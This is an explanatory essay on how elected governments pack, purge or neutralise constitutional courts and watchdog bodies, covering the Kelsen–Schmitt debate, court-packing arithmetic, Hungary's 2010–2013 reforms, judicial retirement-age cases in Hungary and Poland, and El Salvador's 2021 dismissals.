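# How governments capture constitutional courts and watchdog bodies, and whether AI oversight bodies could resist

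## What constitutional courts and watchdogs are for, and what they depend on

A constitutional court can strike down laws that conflict with the constitution. Many democracies also have other bodies with narrower jobs. An election commission runs the vote, an audit office checks how ministries spend public money, and an ombudsman takes up citizens' complaints against officials. These are all guardian bodies, meaning courts, commissions or offices that have no ordinary superior and exist to check those who hold power.

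In recent decades, elected governments in Hungary, Poland, Venezuela and elsewhere have taken over constitutional courts and watchdogs or stopped them from working, mostly by passing laws and filling posts rather than by force. A body overseeing the companies that build advanced AI would face a related difficulty, because it too would have to constrain people with more money and power than it has.

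### Kelsen's court and Schmitt's objection

The classic case for a constitutional court comes from Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution and then sat on the court it created. Lars Vinx explains Kelsen's reasoning in *The Guardian of the Constitution*, a collection of the main texts. Every legal act gets its authority from a higher rule: a judge decides a case under a statute, and parliament passes the statute under the constitution. Parliament has far more discretion than a judge, but Kelsen thought this was only a difference of degree. Nobody objects when a higher authority checks whether a junior official followed the statute, so a court may also check whether parliament followed the constitution. Without that check, the constitution is only second-rate law. Kelsen added that minorities need the protection, and that a federal state needs an impartial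 referee between the centre and the regions. *The Illiberal Abuse of Constitutional Courts in Europe* (Castillo-Ortiz 2019) quotes a further condition he set, that neither parliament nor government may hold this power, because their own acts are under review.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt replied in a 1931 book that constitutional clauses are often so vague that reasonable people disagree about what they require. He argued that a court ruling on them is therefore making political decisions and acting as a legislator. He predicted that such a court would bring politics into the courts rather than take it out of constitutional conflict. He didn't trust parliament either, because he saw it as a set of parties pursuing sectional interests. He concluded that the constitution's guardian had to be the head of the executive. In Weimar Germany that was the president, who could issue emergency decrees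 under Article 48 of the constitution.

A real case followed within a year or so, when the conservative chancellor, Franz von Papen, used a presidential emergency decree in July 1932 to depose the government of Prussia, the largest German state and a stronghold of the social democrats. Prussia went to court rather than resist by force. The case was heard by the Staatsgerichtshof, a special tribunal for disputes between the centre and the states, where Schmitt appeared as counsel for the federal government. In October the judges held that Prussia had violated no duty and that the chancellor could not remove its ministers permanently, but they left him in control of the Prussian administration for the time being. According to Vinx, Kelsen criticised the judges for deferring to the president, who was responsible for executing their judgments, and letting stand the effects of a decree they seemed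 to think unconstitutional. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Hermann Göring took over as commissioner for Prussia.

Schmitt's diagnosis is hard to dismiss, because constitutional judges do have political discretion. Kelsen himself accepted that every legal decision is partly discretionary. Schmitt's remedy is much weaker, since it would have made the president the judge of his own decree. Kelsen also seems too hopeful in thinking that a proper constitutional court would have avoided the muddle. Such a court would have had a clearer power to annul the decree, but it would still have depended on the same president to carry out the ruling.

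Castillo-Ortiz describes how European countries coming out of dictatorship after 1945 adopted constitutional courts on Kelsen's model to stabilise their new democracies, and gave them lists of fundamental rights to enforce, which Kelsen's original design had lacked. These courts are now the most common form of constitutional review in Europe. Bassok argues in *The Schmitelsen Court* that a new kind of court has appeared, with the form Kelsen wanted but the mission and source of legitimacy that Schmitt had reserved for the president.

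### The fourth branch

A court can act only when someone brings a case. It cannot count ballots or go through a ministry's accounts, so later constitution-writers created specialist bodies that could. Chapter Nine of South Africa's constitution is the usual model. It lists an Auditor-General, an Electoral Commission and a Human Rights Commission among its "State Institutions Protecting Constitutional Democracy". In *The New Fourth Branch*, Mark Tushnet (2021) reads the chapter as giving these bodies the same standing as parliament and the president. Pal (2016) traces the same idea through the design of election commissions. Many other bodies could count as part of this fourth branch. *Independent Regulatory and Oversight (Fourth-Branch) Institutions*, a primer from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, includes public service commissions, which keep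 civil service appointments impartial.

Tushnet (2020), in *Institutions Protecting Constitutional Democracy*, argues that the three traditional branches are not enough because of a particular type of conflict of interest. The clearest example is elections, where the politicians who write and administer the rules are the ones who win or lose by them. Political parties make this worse, because a party that controls both parliament and the executive has little reason to use one to check the other. The legal theorist Tarunabh Khaitan calls the specialist bodies that address this problem guarantor institutions. In his view, their job is to provide a lasting and credible guarantee for constitutional rules that powerful people have both the motive and the means to break.

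Tushnet (2021) concluded from case studies of anti-corruption work, election management and audit that fourth-branch bodies do not always protect constitutional democracy and sometimes undermine it.

### Five things a guardian body needs from others

Guardian bodies depend most on five things that other people give them: appointment, tenure, legal powers, money and information, and obedience.

Appointment decides who sits on the body. In 1990 President Carlos Menem of Argentina raised the number of Supreme Court judges from five to nine, which gave him four seats to fill at once. Argentines came to call the result the "automatic Menemist majority." *Comparative court-packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2023), a survey of such episodes around the world, quotes his justification: "why should I be the only President who won't appoint his own Supreme Court?"

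Tenure is the members' security in office. Kelsen himself lost it when he had to leave the Austrian court after a constitutional reform in 1929.

A court or watchdog can decide only what its legal powers allow. The Weimar tribunal could settle disputes between the central government and the states but could not annul an unconstitutional statute. Scholars and politicians debated whether to give it that power, but the Weimar constitution never did.

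Courts and watchdogs need money and information to do their daily work. In another of Kosař and Šipulová's cases, President Melgarejo of Bolivia withheld the Supreme Court judges' salaries for so long that all but the chief justice resigned. Similarly, an audit office cannot do its job if ministries don't hand over their records.

A court's ruling takes effect only if the government obeys it, and the Prussian case shows what happens when judges doubt that it will. Kosař and Šipulová note, however, that a regime loses legitimacy when it openly refuses to carry out judgments, which helps to explain why so many leaders prefer to change the judges instead.

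Courts and watchdogs get all of these from the institutions they review. Parliament or the president fills the seats. Whoever has the votes to amend the relevant law can rewrite terms of office and jurisdiction. The finance ministry pays the salaries, other ministries hold the files, and officials and police carry out the rulings. Some protections are unwritten. *Decay or Erosion* (Šipulová and Kosař, 2024) gives the example of countries where the most senior judge by custom becomes chief justice, which leaves politicians little choice. Such customs are strong while politicians believe in them, but a new government can drop them by passing an ordinary law.

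Adding another guardian, such as an independent council to choose the judges or a court to supervise the election commission, recreates the problem, because somebody has to appoint, pay and obey the new body too. In Thailand the election commission answers to judges and other formally independent institutions, and the Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Understanding election commissions as interdependent institutions* warns that this can be just as problematic as answering to politicians. Cutting the body off from everyone doesn't solve the problem either. Tushnet (2018), in *Institutions Protecting Democracy*, concludes from a South African anti-corruption inquiry that guardians need both independence from political actors and some accountability to them.

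A designer can spread the five supports among many actors, so that no single election winner can withdraw them all. In *Designing Resistance*, a study of institutional design for International IDEA, Bisarya and Rogers (2023) compare the task to making buildings more earthquake-resistant when nobody can make them earthquake-proof. They suggest giving the opposition, however small, explicit powers to check the majority.

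### What counts as capture

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of democratic checks by leaders who came to power through elections. Bisarya and Rogers add that it proceeds by legal means, which is true of much of it but not all. Krim (2026) points out in *Democratic Erosion in Central Europe* that European courts found central parts of Poland's judicial changes plainly unlawful, and treats legal and illegal steps as techniques that often occur together.

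Capture means bringing a guardian body under the control of the people it ought to check, so that it serves them. A government neutralises a body by leaving it in place but unable to make decisions, enforce them or be heard. Unlike a neutralised court, a captured one can still issue rulings that help the government.

One route to capture is court-packing, which means changing a court's membership outside the normal cycle to gain a friendly majority, whether by adding, removing or replacing judges. Kosař and Šipulová count a change as court-packing only if it affects an existing court, somebody actively drives it, it departs from constitutional norms (including unwritten ones), and it creates a new majority or weakens the old one. Their definition does not depend on the government's motive or the judges' later conduct, so a court can be packed without being captured if the new judges rule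 independently.

Most political appointments are not court-packing under this definition. When Justice Anthony Kennedy retired from the US Supreme Court and President Trump appointed Brett Kavanaugh, the court's balance shifted, but Trump was filling an ordinary vacancy under the existing rules. Enlarging a court is not necessarily packing either. The EU's General Court grew from 28 judges to 54, and the Czech Supreme Administrative Court from 13 to 33. Both increases took years, and the Czech one spanned several presidents and justice ministers and required the chief justice's consent.

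An outsider can get a long way with three questions.

- Did the government change the rules on membership or powers in the middle of members' terms, with immediate effect?
- Did one side gain all the new seats?
- Did rulings in cases the government cares about change once the new members arrived?

Menem's expansion fails on the first two questions, and the nickname for his majority suggests an answer to the third. On the question about seats, a government can gain a great deal without reaching a majority. Kosař and Šipulová imagine a government that has five friendly judges on a court of thirteen and adds two more. Seven out of fifteen is still a minority, but if the court needs a supermajority (more than a simple majority) to strike down a law, seven may be enough to block every such decision.

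A change in a court's rulings is weak evidence of capture on its own, because ordinary vacancies can also change a court. Congress defeated Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 plan to add up to six justices to the US Supreme Court, but by the end of 1941 deaths and retirements had let him nominate seven of the nine. Evidence from rulings also arrives late, when the new members already have secure terms, so it is more useful for confirming capture than for warning of it. Sometimes people also disagree about whether an appointment broke the rules. Amy Coney Barrett joined the Court just before the 2020 presidential election, and whether that was irregular depends on whether there was an unwritten rule against confirming a justice so close to an election.

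### When changing a court is legitimate

Some changes that meet the definition of court-packing are defensible. After 1989 Czechoslovakia removed communist-era judges through vetting and reappointment, and few people thought this wrong, because the old regime had totally controlled the courts. Kosař and Šipulová list five justifications that governments commonly offer: a transition to democracy, widespread judicial corruption, an earlier illegitimate packing, an unrepresentative court, and inefficiency. They attach conditions to these justifications. For example, a response to earlier packing should be proportionate, and an attempt to rebalance a court should have support from several parties.

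The legal scholar Tom Daly has proposed a checklist for the same purpose, which the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Court-Packing in Comparative Perspective* describes as extremely helpful. It covers the democratic context, the stated purpose, the alternatives, the process, and the risk that the next government will do the same. Tushnet, by contrast, argues in the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Court-Packing* that nobody can judge a change to a court apart from the political programme it serves, such as land reform that the old judges would have blocked. He may well be right about the final moral judgement, but the procedural questions are more useful for telling capture from reform while it is happening, because every government that packs a court says its cause is good.

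### The elected majority's complaint

Governments accused of capture argue that voters elected them to carry out a programme, and that unelected judges and commissioners, many of them chosen by the parties that lost, stood in the way. In its general form, this argument is respectable. Judges' terms rarely line up with elections, so a new government may have few or no appointments to make before it faces the voters again. Outgoing governments sometimes add to the grievance, as Poland's did in 2015 when it filled two seats on the constitutional court before they were vacant.

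The argument also belongs to a scholarly tradition called political constitutionalism. Castillo-Ortiz traces its British form to a lecture by J.A.G. Griffith, published in 1979, in which Griffith argued that "political decisions should be taken by politicians". Griffith regarded rights as political claims for elected people to accept or reject, and suspected that written constitutions and supreme courts mostly preserve the existing distribution of power. Richard Bellamy later objected that constitutional review gives judges a power over public decisions that ordinary citizens do not have. Both wanted to constrain power and thought elected legislatures would do it better than courts, so their argument was not a pretext for autocracy.

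Bisarya and Rogers accept part of the complaint. They observe that backsliding leaders are often popular and draw on real frustration with politics, and they advise designers to be careful with devices that block majorities. They distinguish policy decisions, where a majority should have more room to govern, from changes to the basic rules of democracy, which no one-time majority should be able to make alone. By that distinction, a government may fairly complain about a court that keeps striking down its tax or welfare policy, but it has a much weaker case for changing who sits on the body that will judge the next election.

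The complaint also fits badly with what the accused governments later did. Griffith's position implies weaker courts, whoever is in office. In Hungary, Poland and Turkey, the three countries Castillo-Ortiz compares, governments reduced their constitutional courts' power to act against them, but they did not abolish the courts or leave the final decision to an open parliamentary contest. They sought leverage over the judges and then used the courts to get around the constitution, which conflicts with both Griffith's view and Kelsen's.

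## Taking a majority of the seats

A government that wants a constitutional court to rule in its favor needs the votes of most of its judges. Kosař and Šipulová sorted dozens of episodes of court-packing, nearly all since the Second World War, into three forms. Expanding means adding friendly judges, emptying means removing hostile ones without replacing them, and swapping means replacing hostile judges with friendly ones.

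### Expanding, emptying and swapping

Expanding the court is the most common method, perhaps because it looks compatible with the rule of law. No judge loses a job, and the government can usually say that the court is overworked. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government enlarged the Turkish Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 17, and Honduras enlarged its Supreme Court from nine to 15. If the court already has vacancies, the government can fill those as well as the new seats. When Boris Yeltsin's 1993 constitution raised the Russian Constitutional Court from 15 seats to 19, only 13 of the old seats were filled, so he had six to fill instead of four.

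Emptying a court is harder to defend in public, since it attacks sitting judges more openly and leaves fewer people to hear cases. Outright cuts in the number of seats are rare, and almost all the cuts Kosař and Šipulová found were reversals of an earlier enlargement. Argentina's Supreme Court went up to seven judges under President Frondizi, down to five after the 1966 coup, up to nine under Menem and back to five after a 2006 reform. A less conspicuous method is to leave vacancies open. The Czech president Václav Klaus refused to nominate a candidate for the Constitutional Court, which severely restricted its work between 2003 and 2005, although Kosař and Šipulová admit that calling this court-packing is controversial. A court president friendly to the government can also sideline colleagues. In 2017 the head of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal forced its vice-president to take leave for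 the last months of his term.

Swapping covers the widest range of techniques. Governments have lowered judges' retirement ages, vetted their pasts, impeached or prosecuted them, and offered them generous terms to leave. In the worst cases, judges were physically attacked.

Governments often combine these forms. In Poland in 2015, President Andrzej Duda refused to appoint three constitutional judges whom the outgoing parliament had validly chosen. The new majority then filled those three seats and the two that the old parliament had tried to fill too early.

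### Counting the moves

Suppose a court has *n* seats, with *L* judges loyal to the government and the rest opposed. The opponents then lead by *n* − 2*L*. Adding a loyal judge or removing an opponent cuts that lead by one. Replacing an opponent with a loyal judge cuts it by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one. To gain a majority, the government therefore needs more than *n* − 2*L* additions or removals, or more than (*n* − 2*L*)/2 replacements.

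For example, on a court of 11 with four loyal judges, the opponents lead by three.

| Method | Moves needed | Loyal judges afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Adding loyal judges | 4 | 8 of 15 |
| Removing opponents | 4 | 4 of 7 |
| Replacing opponents | 2 | 6 of 11 |

A mixture also works. One replacement and two additions would give the government seven judges out of 13.

Replacing sitting members takes the fewest moves, but each time the government must remove a particular person, who may resist or sue. That may be why governments more often add seats, even though this takes about twice as many moves.

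The formula treats every judge as a reliable vote for one side, which is rarely true. It also leaves out the smaller panels in which many courts decide cases. A government may need to control only the panel that hears election disputes or disciplines judges, though Hugo Chávez arranged his 2004 enlargement of Venezuela's Supreme Court to give himself a majority on every panel.

### How staggered terms slow a takeover

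If judges' terms end at different times, a new government has to wait for seats. On a court of 15 judges with nine-year terms and evenly spaced vacancies, a seat opens about every seven months. A parliament that sits for four years therefore fills about 6.7 seats (15 ÷ 9 × 4), fewer than the eight needed for a majority. The eighth vacancy comes after 4.8 years, when voters have already had another chance to remove the government. With twelve-year terms, a four-year parliament fills only five seats, and the eighth vacancy comes after 6.4 years.

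Staggered terms offer less protection than they seem to, because a new government usually starts with some sympathetic judges on the court. Suppose the 15 judges serve nine-year terms, three already lean the government's way, and vacancies arise at the same rate in both camps. In four years the government replaces four ninths of the other 12 judges, or about five, which gives it a majority of eight. With twelve-year terms, it would need to start with five sympathetic judges to reach eight. Staggering also does little against a government that wins twice, since in eight years it can fill 13 of the 15 seats under nine-year terms.

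Real vacancies also tend to bunch, because judges resign or die and parties fail to agree on successors. *Constitutional Court Regression in Post-Democratic Transition* (Rishan, 2024) reports that Hungary took seven years to fill all 11 of its court's original seats. When a deadlock leaves seats empty, a party that wins the next election by a landslide can fill them without the other parties' agreement.

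### Hungary from 2010 to 2013

The conservative party Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán, and its Christian Democrat allies won the 2010 election with two thirds of the seats in parliament. The Constitutional Court had 11 seats at the time. A committee with one member from each parliamentary party had to agree on a nominee for judge, and two thirds of MPs then had to approve the nominee.

These rules had produced a court that was more balanced than neutral, because each side usually got some of its own candidates elected. Szente (2016), in *The Political Orientation of the Members of the Hungarian Constitutional Court*, counts only two or three judges in the court's history who were candidates of all the parties. When Fidesz took office, the court had nine judges and two empty seats. The left had nominated four of the judges, the right had nominated four, and the ninth was a compromise candidate.

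The government changed the nominating committee first. A constitutional amendment in June 2010 gave parties places on it in proportion to their seats in parliament, so the governing bloc gained a majority. *Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's "One-Party Elected" Constitutional Court Judges* (Eötvös Károly Institute, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2015) points out that a party with two thirds of parliament could now nominate and elect judges without opposition support. That summer the governing bloc filled the two empty seats with István Stumpf, a former minister under Orbán, and Mihály Bihari, a former president of the court who had once been a Socialist MP.

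In 2011 the government raised the number of judges from 11 to 15. In June parliament elected five judges, four for the new seats and one to replace a judge who had left, and they joined the court on 1 September. The government said the court needed more judges because it would soon hear individual complaints from citizens. *Court-Packing Accomplished* (Szente, 2023) reports that such complaints now make up most of the court's decisions, so the argument had some merit. But a heavier workload doesn't explain why one side should choose all the new judges. The law made ministers and party leaders wait four years before joining the court, but it did not cover ordinary MPs, and in 2011 a politician moved straight from parliament to the bench for the first time.

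Parliament also took over choosing the court's president, whom the judges had previously elected. German politicians also choose the head of their constitutional court, but Hungary's governing parties could now do so without compromising with anyone. Szente notes that the government made these changes by amending the old constitution, although a new one was due to take effect in January 2012. Waiting would have let the existing judges decide some sensitive cases and elect their own president for another three years.

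From January 2012 judges' terms rose from nine years to twelve, and judges could no longer stand for re-election. Szente counts these as the only good changes in the package. A judge who can't be re-elected has less reason to please politicians, and longer terms slow down the next government that wants to pack the court. But they also protected the judges this government had just chosen. In December 2013 parliament dropped the age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, after trying to make ordinary judges retire at 62. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union noted that some of the new judges could now stay until 2023.

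The judges elected under the new rules became a majority in April 2013, after Bihari and another judge, András Holló, retired and László Salamon and Imre Juhász took their seats.

| Date | Judges on the court | Elected under the 2010 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2010 | 11 | 2 |
| September 2011 | 15 | 7 |
| April 2013 | 15 | 8 |
| End of 2014 | 15 | 11 |

Adding four seats gave the government a majority about a year and a half sooner, and within one parliament. If the court had stayed at 11 and the same judges had left on the same dates, the government would have had only four appointees in April 2013 and would not have reached a majority of six until the autumn of 2014, after the next election.

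Party labels are a poor guide to how the judges voted. Counting them would put the date earlier, since the right had nominated six of the 11 judges, including Stumpf and Bihari, by July 2010. But the court went on striking down important government laws for almost three years. Szente looked at 37 divided rulings on the new majority's legislation between 2010 and 2014. Bihari supported the government in a quarter of those he took part in, Stumpf in fewer than half, and István Balsai, a former governing-party MP who joined in 2011, in 97 per cent.

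April 2013 fits the rulings much better. The Eötvös Károly Institute and its partners examined 23 politically important decisions from 2011 to 2014. None of the ten decisions made before the new majority favoured the government, but ten of the 13 made afterwards did. The organisations chose the cases themselves, and because the court doesn't publish its votes, they counted a judge who wrote no dissent as agreeing with the result. Parliament had also amended the constitution in March 2013, so the judges were working with a different text. But the amendment can't explain why most of the new judges were already dissenting in the government's favour when they were in the minority.

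### Why the two-thirds rule failed

A two-thirds rule for electing judges gives a veto to any group with more than a third of parliament. While both main camps are that large, they have to bargain. Once one camp has two thirds, nobody else can veto its choices, and the rule then protects those choices from later governments. A government with an ordinary majority can't elect replacements alone or amend the constitution to change the system back.

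Hungary's old nominating committee was a second safeguard. Its decisions depended on how many parties agreed, not how many seats they held, so even a landslide winner needed another party's agreement. But two thirds of MPs could change the committee by amending the constitution. They could also remove a stricter safeguard, and in July 2010 they repealed a clause calling for a four-fifths vote in constitution-making. Rishan concludes that writing judicial independence into a constitution doesn't always protect judges if the constitution is easy to amend.

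A party can win two thirds of the seats in parliament with less than two thirds of the vote. Szente attributes the Fidesz supermajority partly to a disproportionate electoral system. Suppose a parliament has 200 seats, half representing single districts and half shared out in proportion to votes. A party with half the vote gets 50 of the proportional seats. If its support is evenly spread and its opponents are divided, it might also come first in 85 of the 100 districts, giving it 135 seats in total, just over two thirds.

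The winner can then rewrite the electoral system. Under the new Hungarian rules, a party whose candidate won a district got extra votes for its national list, based on the size of the win. In 2014 the court, which by then had its new majority, let this "winner compensation" stand. Fidesz governed with a two-thirds majority for 14 years in total, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026). It was below two thirds between 2015 and 2018, but it had already chosen 11 of the court's 15 judges.

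One alternative, which Wolkenstein suggests in *Remedying the Anti-Liberal Capture of Constitutional Courts*, is to require two or more bodies to choose judges together. Where one party already controls several state institutions, he thinks an independent commission may work better. He cites Ontario, where a committee shortlists three candidates for each judicial vacancy and the attorney general must choose one of them.

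The extra vetoes in these arrangements make a court harder to pack, but they also make it easier to leave seats empty. Kosař and Šipulová find that politicians block appointments more often in countries where more of them take part in the process, because a single refusal is enough. The Hungarian evidence suggests that the most useful safeguard would be one that works however many seats a party holds in parliament, and that the party can't repeal with those seats alone.

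### The defence that Hungary followed its own rules

Defenders of these changes can say that Hungary followed its own amendment procedure throughout. Two thirds of MPs approved the new constitution, as the old one required. Most opposition parties boycotted the parliamentary debate on it, saying they did not want to help dismantle democracy, which makes it harder for them to complain that nobody consulted them. The far-right opposition party Jobbik also supported two of the new judges, so the changes to the court were not purely the work of one party.

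The defence is largely right about the constitutional amendments, but "throughout" is too strong. The opposition protested that some nominees lacked the qualifications the law required, and the EU's Court of Justice later found that the forced retirement of ordinary judges broke EU law.

Critics answer that the procedure was meant to make government and opposition compromise. In 2013 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, said that holding two thirds of the seats did not free a governing coalition from the duty to seek consensus and accommodate minority views. In March of that year, Scheppele told the US Helsinki Commission that the government had amended its new constitution four times in 15 months, each time using only its own bloc's votes and rejecting every opposition proposal.

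The critics' legal case is weaker than their political one. The old constitution required a two-thirds vote for amendments, and its drafters could have required the consent of a second party if they had wanted it. But a government can pack a court without breaking any written rule. Scholars call this constitutional hardball, which Daly (2022), in *"Good" Court-Packing?*, describes as using technically permissible powers in ways that violate shared understandings of the constitution. An amendment procedure determines who may change the rules, but it doesn't ensure that the court will be independent of the government afterwards. In Hungary, the people whose laws the court had to review had chosen most of its judges.

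Any party that later wins two thirds of the seats in parliament can use the same procedure. In July 2026 the new governing party, Tisza, elected its nominee Pál Sonnevend to the court by 138 votes to six, as ta3 reported in *Maďarsko má nového ústavného sudcu* (2026), and this time Fidesz boycotted the vote.

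## Removing members before their terms end

A government can add seats to a court to outvote the judges it inherits, but this doesn't help with posts that only one person holds, such as the presidency of a supreme court or the office of attorney general. To fill such a post early, the government has to remove the holder, and tenure rules usually forbid dismissing a judge just for being unwelcome. Some governments have changed a general rule, such as the retirement age, to force out the people they want gone. Others have closed an office and reopened it under a new name, or dismissed people openly.

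### Lowering the retirement age

Since 1869, Hungarian judges had been able to serve until age 70. In April 2011, just before the final vote on the new constitution, the governing majority added a rule that judges must retire at the general retirement age, then 62. *The Early Retirement Age of the Hungarian Judges* (Halmai, 2017) reports that the majority added the rule without consulting anyone or studying its effects. Judges who were already 62 by January 2012 had to leave on 30 June, and those who turned 62 during the year had to leave at the end of it.

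The change forced out about 274 people. Halmai puts this at roughly a tenth of the judiciary, but the European Commission (2013) includes public prosecutors in the same figure. Older judges tend to hold the senior posts, so the law affected the senior ranks most. Four of the five appeal court presidents had to leave, along with six of the 20 county court presidents and 20 of the 74 Supreme Court judges. Parliament had also frozen judicial appointments from June 2011 until January 2012, which prevented the serving Supreme Court president from choosing new court leaders before a new administration took over.

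The Constitutional Court struck the law down in July 2012, when judges elected under the 2010 rules were still a minority on it. Several of those judges dissented. Some argued that judicial independence protects judges' freedom to decide cases but not their tenure. Others said that the retirement age also appeared in a constitutional amendment, which the court had no power to review. Halmai thinks the second group had a point, but the majority answered that the constitution referred to a "general" retirement age, while the pension law set different ages for different generations.

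The ruling came too late to prevent any of the dismissals. Hungary's president had signed the last batch ten days earlier, and the court said its decision could not by itself reinstate the judges. Orbán announced the next day that the system would stay. The head of the new National Judicial Office, which now ran the courts, told the dismissed judges to sue in the labour courts.

In November 2012 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled against Hungary, in an age discrimination case brought by the European Commission. The government said the change would set a single retirement age across the public sector and create more openings for young lawyers. The court accepted both aims but found that the law served neither properly, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (2012). Hungary was about to raise the general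 retirement age from 62 to 65 over eight years, yet it had cut the judges' retirement age by eight years at once. Replacing eight age groups in a single year would help young lawyers only briefly, because the new judges would occupy the posts for decades.

In March 2013 parliament passed a law to comply, setting a new age limit of 65, phased in by 2023. Retired judges could return with back pay, take a year's salary as compensation, or go on standby. But former court presidents could return to that post only if it was still vacant. Judges who had complained to the European Court of Human Rights the year before said that only two such senior posts were vacant nationwide, according to a case summary on Lexploria, a legal database. Hungary had assured the EU court in 2012 that recruiting new judges would not affect reinstatement, according to the European Court of Human Rights in *J.B. and Others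 v. Hungary* (2018).

Halmai reports that 164 judges sued and that the labour courts ruled in favour of all of them. Only 56 asked to return, mostly to ordinary judicial work rather than their old leadership posts. The Commission declared itself satisfied and closed the case in November 2013. Hungary had lost in every court that had ruled by then, but it kept most of the new court leaders.

### Why Poland's judges got their posts back

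Poland tried something similar with a law that took effect in April 2018 and lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. It affected 27 of the court's 72 judges, including the First President, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose six-year constitutional term ran until April 2020. The constitutional scholar Wojciech Sadurski called this "one of the most striking instances of changing the Constitution by statute".

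A judge who wanted to stay past 65 could ask Poland's president for permission. The law set no criteria for his decision and allowed no appeal. This gave any judge approaching 65 a reason to please the president, and in that respect the law was worse than Hungary's.

Poland defended the law before the EU's Court of Justice, and *Commission v Poland (Independence of the Supreme Court)* (2019) sets out its arguments. Poland argued that each country organises its own courts, and that retirement is not dismissal, since a retired judge keeps the title, immunity and proper pay. It also argued that a rule applying automatically to everyone cannot put pressure on anyone, but the president's power to make exceptions badly weakens this argument. The court agreed that countries organise their own courts, but said they must respect EU law when they do. In June 2019 it ruled against Poland on both the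 retirement age and the president's discretion.

By then the judges had been back at work for months.

| | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| First judges had to leave | 30 June 2012 | 4 July 2018 |
| Interim order from the EU court | None | 19 October 2018 |
| Final judgment | 6 November 2012 | 24 June 2019 |
| Parliament voted to let judges return | March 2013 | November 2018 |
| Senior posts restored | Only if still vacant | Yes |

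The EU court decided the Hungarian case in five months and the Polish one in eight, so the speed of the final judgment does not explain the difference. The Commission also acted earlier against Hungary. It opened proceedings more than five months before the first Hungarian judges had to leave, but sued Poland three months after the Polish judges had left.

The interim order is what helped the Polish judges. Seventeen days after the Commission sued, the court's vice-president told Poland to let the judges continue in the same posts and to stop appointing replacements or a new First President. PAP's *Retired Supreme Court judges summoned to work after EU court's decision* (2018) reported that three days later Gersdorf, who had never accepted that she was retired, called 23 colleagues back to work. Parliament then passed a law treating their service as unbroken. President Duda signed it on 17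 December, the day the full court confirmed the order.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Poland must immediately suspend the application of the provisions of national legislation* (2018) summarises the reasons for that order. If Poland later won, suspending the law would only have made it keep its old system for a few more months, but if Poland lost, waiting might have done irreparable damage. Hungary's judges suffered this kind of damage, because other people had their posts by the time the judges won.

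Some replacements came before the interim order, as Duda had appointed 27 new judges nine days earlier, according to the International Commission of Jurists (2018). But a supreme court can have extra judges and only one president, and nobody had yet been appointed to succeed Gersdorf. Her refusal to leave probably mattered too, since she could act on the order at once without waiting for parliament.

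The two cases also rested on different law. The Hungarian case was about age discrimination, which treats a judge as an employee who has lost a job and can be compensated with money. For Poland, the Commission relied on the EU treaty's requirement that countries provide effective judicial protection. Bogdanowicz and Taborowski (2020), in *How to Save a Supreme Court in a Rule of Law Crisis*, think the Commission had learned from its failure in Hungary. The law had also become more favourable. In February 2018, in a dispute over Portuguese judges' pay, the EU court first read that requirement as protecting the independence of national courts in general, so an argument from judicial independence might well have failed in 2012.

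### Closing an office and refounding it

András Baka, the president of Hungary's Supreme Court, was only 59, too young to be removed under the new retirement age. He had spent 17 years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights before parliament elected him in 2009 to a six-year term. In 2011 he publicly criticised several of the government's plans for the courts, including the early retirements.

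Hungary's new constitution renamed the Supreme Court the Kúria, its historical name, and a transitional provision ended its president's term on 1 January 2012, three and a half years early. A separate law removed the vice-president. All the other judges stayed on at the Kúria (Amnesty International Hungary and Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2021).

The refounding of the court seems to have been a way to dismiss its two leaders, since only they had to go and the other judges stayed. Halmai finds that little changed apart from the court's name and some technical points of jurisdiction. Governments do sometimes need to replace an institution, and a new one may need a new head. The Constitutional Court accepted this argument when the vice-president challenged his removal, ruling by eight votes to seven that the reorganisation justified cutting his term short.

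Baka could not bring a case in Hungary because the constitution itself had ended his term. He went to the European Court of Human Rights, which found in his favour in 2014. In June 2016, four and a half years after his removal, the court's Grand Chamber held in *Baka v. Hungary* that Hungary had violated his right to a fair trial and his freedom of expression. The court could award him money but could not reinstate him, and his term would have ended a year before the Grand Chamber ruled.

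Ten years later Hungary had still not made the legal changes that the judgment called for. Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026) counted nine decisions by the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance, and reported in May that the Kúria's president could still be removed without effective review by an independent judicial body. By then the Kúria's president was someone from the Orbán era, and the party that had just defeated Orbán had a two-thirds majority and would soon be removing office-holders itself. Parliament elected Baka to Hungary's largely ceremonial presidency in August 2026 by 140 votes to six, according to ICTJ's *Hungary Elects Supreme Court Judge Ousted by Orban as New President* (2026).

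A more recent dispute at the Kúria ended better for the judge. In November 2024 its president suspended András Kovács, a critic of how the court allocated cases, from his role as head of a judicial panel. Amnesty International Hungary's *NGO communication under Rule 9(2)* (2026) describes how Kovács sued and won on appeal in June 2025. The appeal judges called the suspension a "de facto removal" with no basis in statute. The Kúria's president dropped his challenge to the ruling in November 2025, and Kovács returned as acting head of a panel. Unlike Baka, Kovács had been removed by an administrative decision, which an ordinary court could overturn.

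When the new constitution took effect, the government also closed the office of the data protection commissioner, András Jóri, before his term was over and gave its work to a new authority with a different head. Jóri did not get his post back, although the EU's Court of Justice later held that the government had violated the independence that EU law guarantees to data protection authorities. The court said a country may reorganise such an authority but has to respect the incumbent's term.

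### Open dismissal in El Salvador

In 2021 El Salvador's legislature removed judges directly, without changing the retirement age or renaming the court. Allies of President Nayib Bukele had just won a two-thirds majority, and at the assembly's first sitting they voted out every judge of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber and then the attorney general. They accused the judges of obstructing the government's pandemic response. The constitution allowed two thirds of the assembly to remove such judges, but only for specific causes already set out in law.

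That same night, the judges ruled their dismissal unconstitutional. The assembly ignored the ruling and swore in replacements, who later allowed Bukele to run for a second consecutive term. None of the dismissed judges returned. El Salvador had no equivalent of the EU's court, which can order a quick reinstatement, and its police and officials obeyed the replacements.

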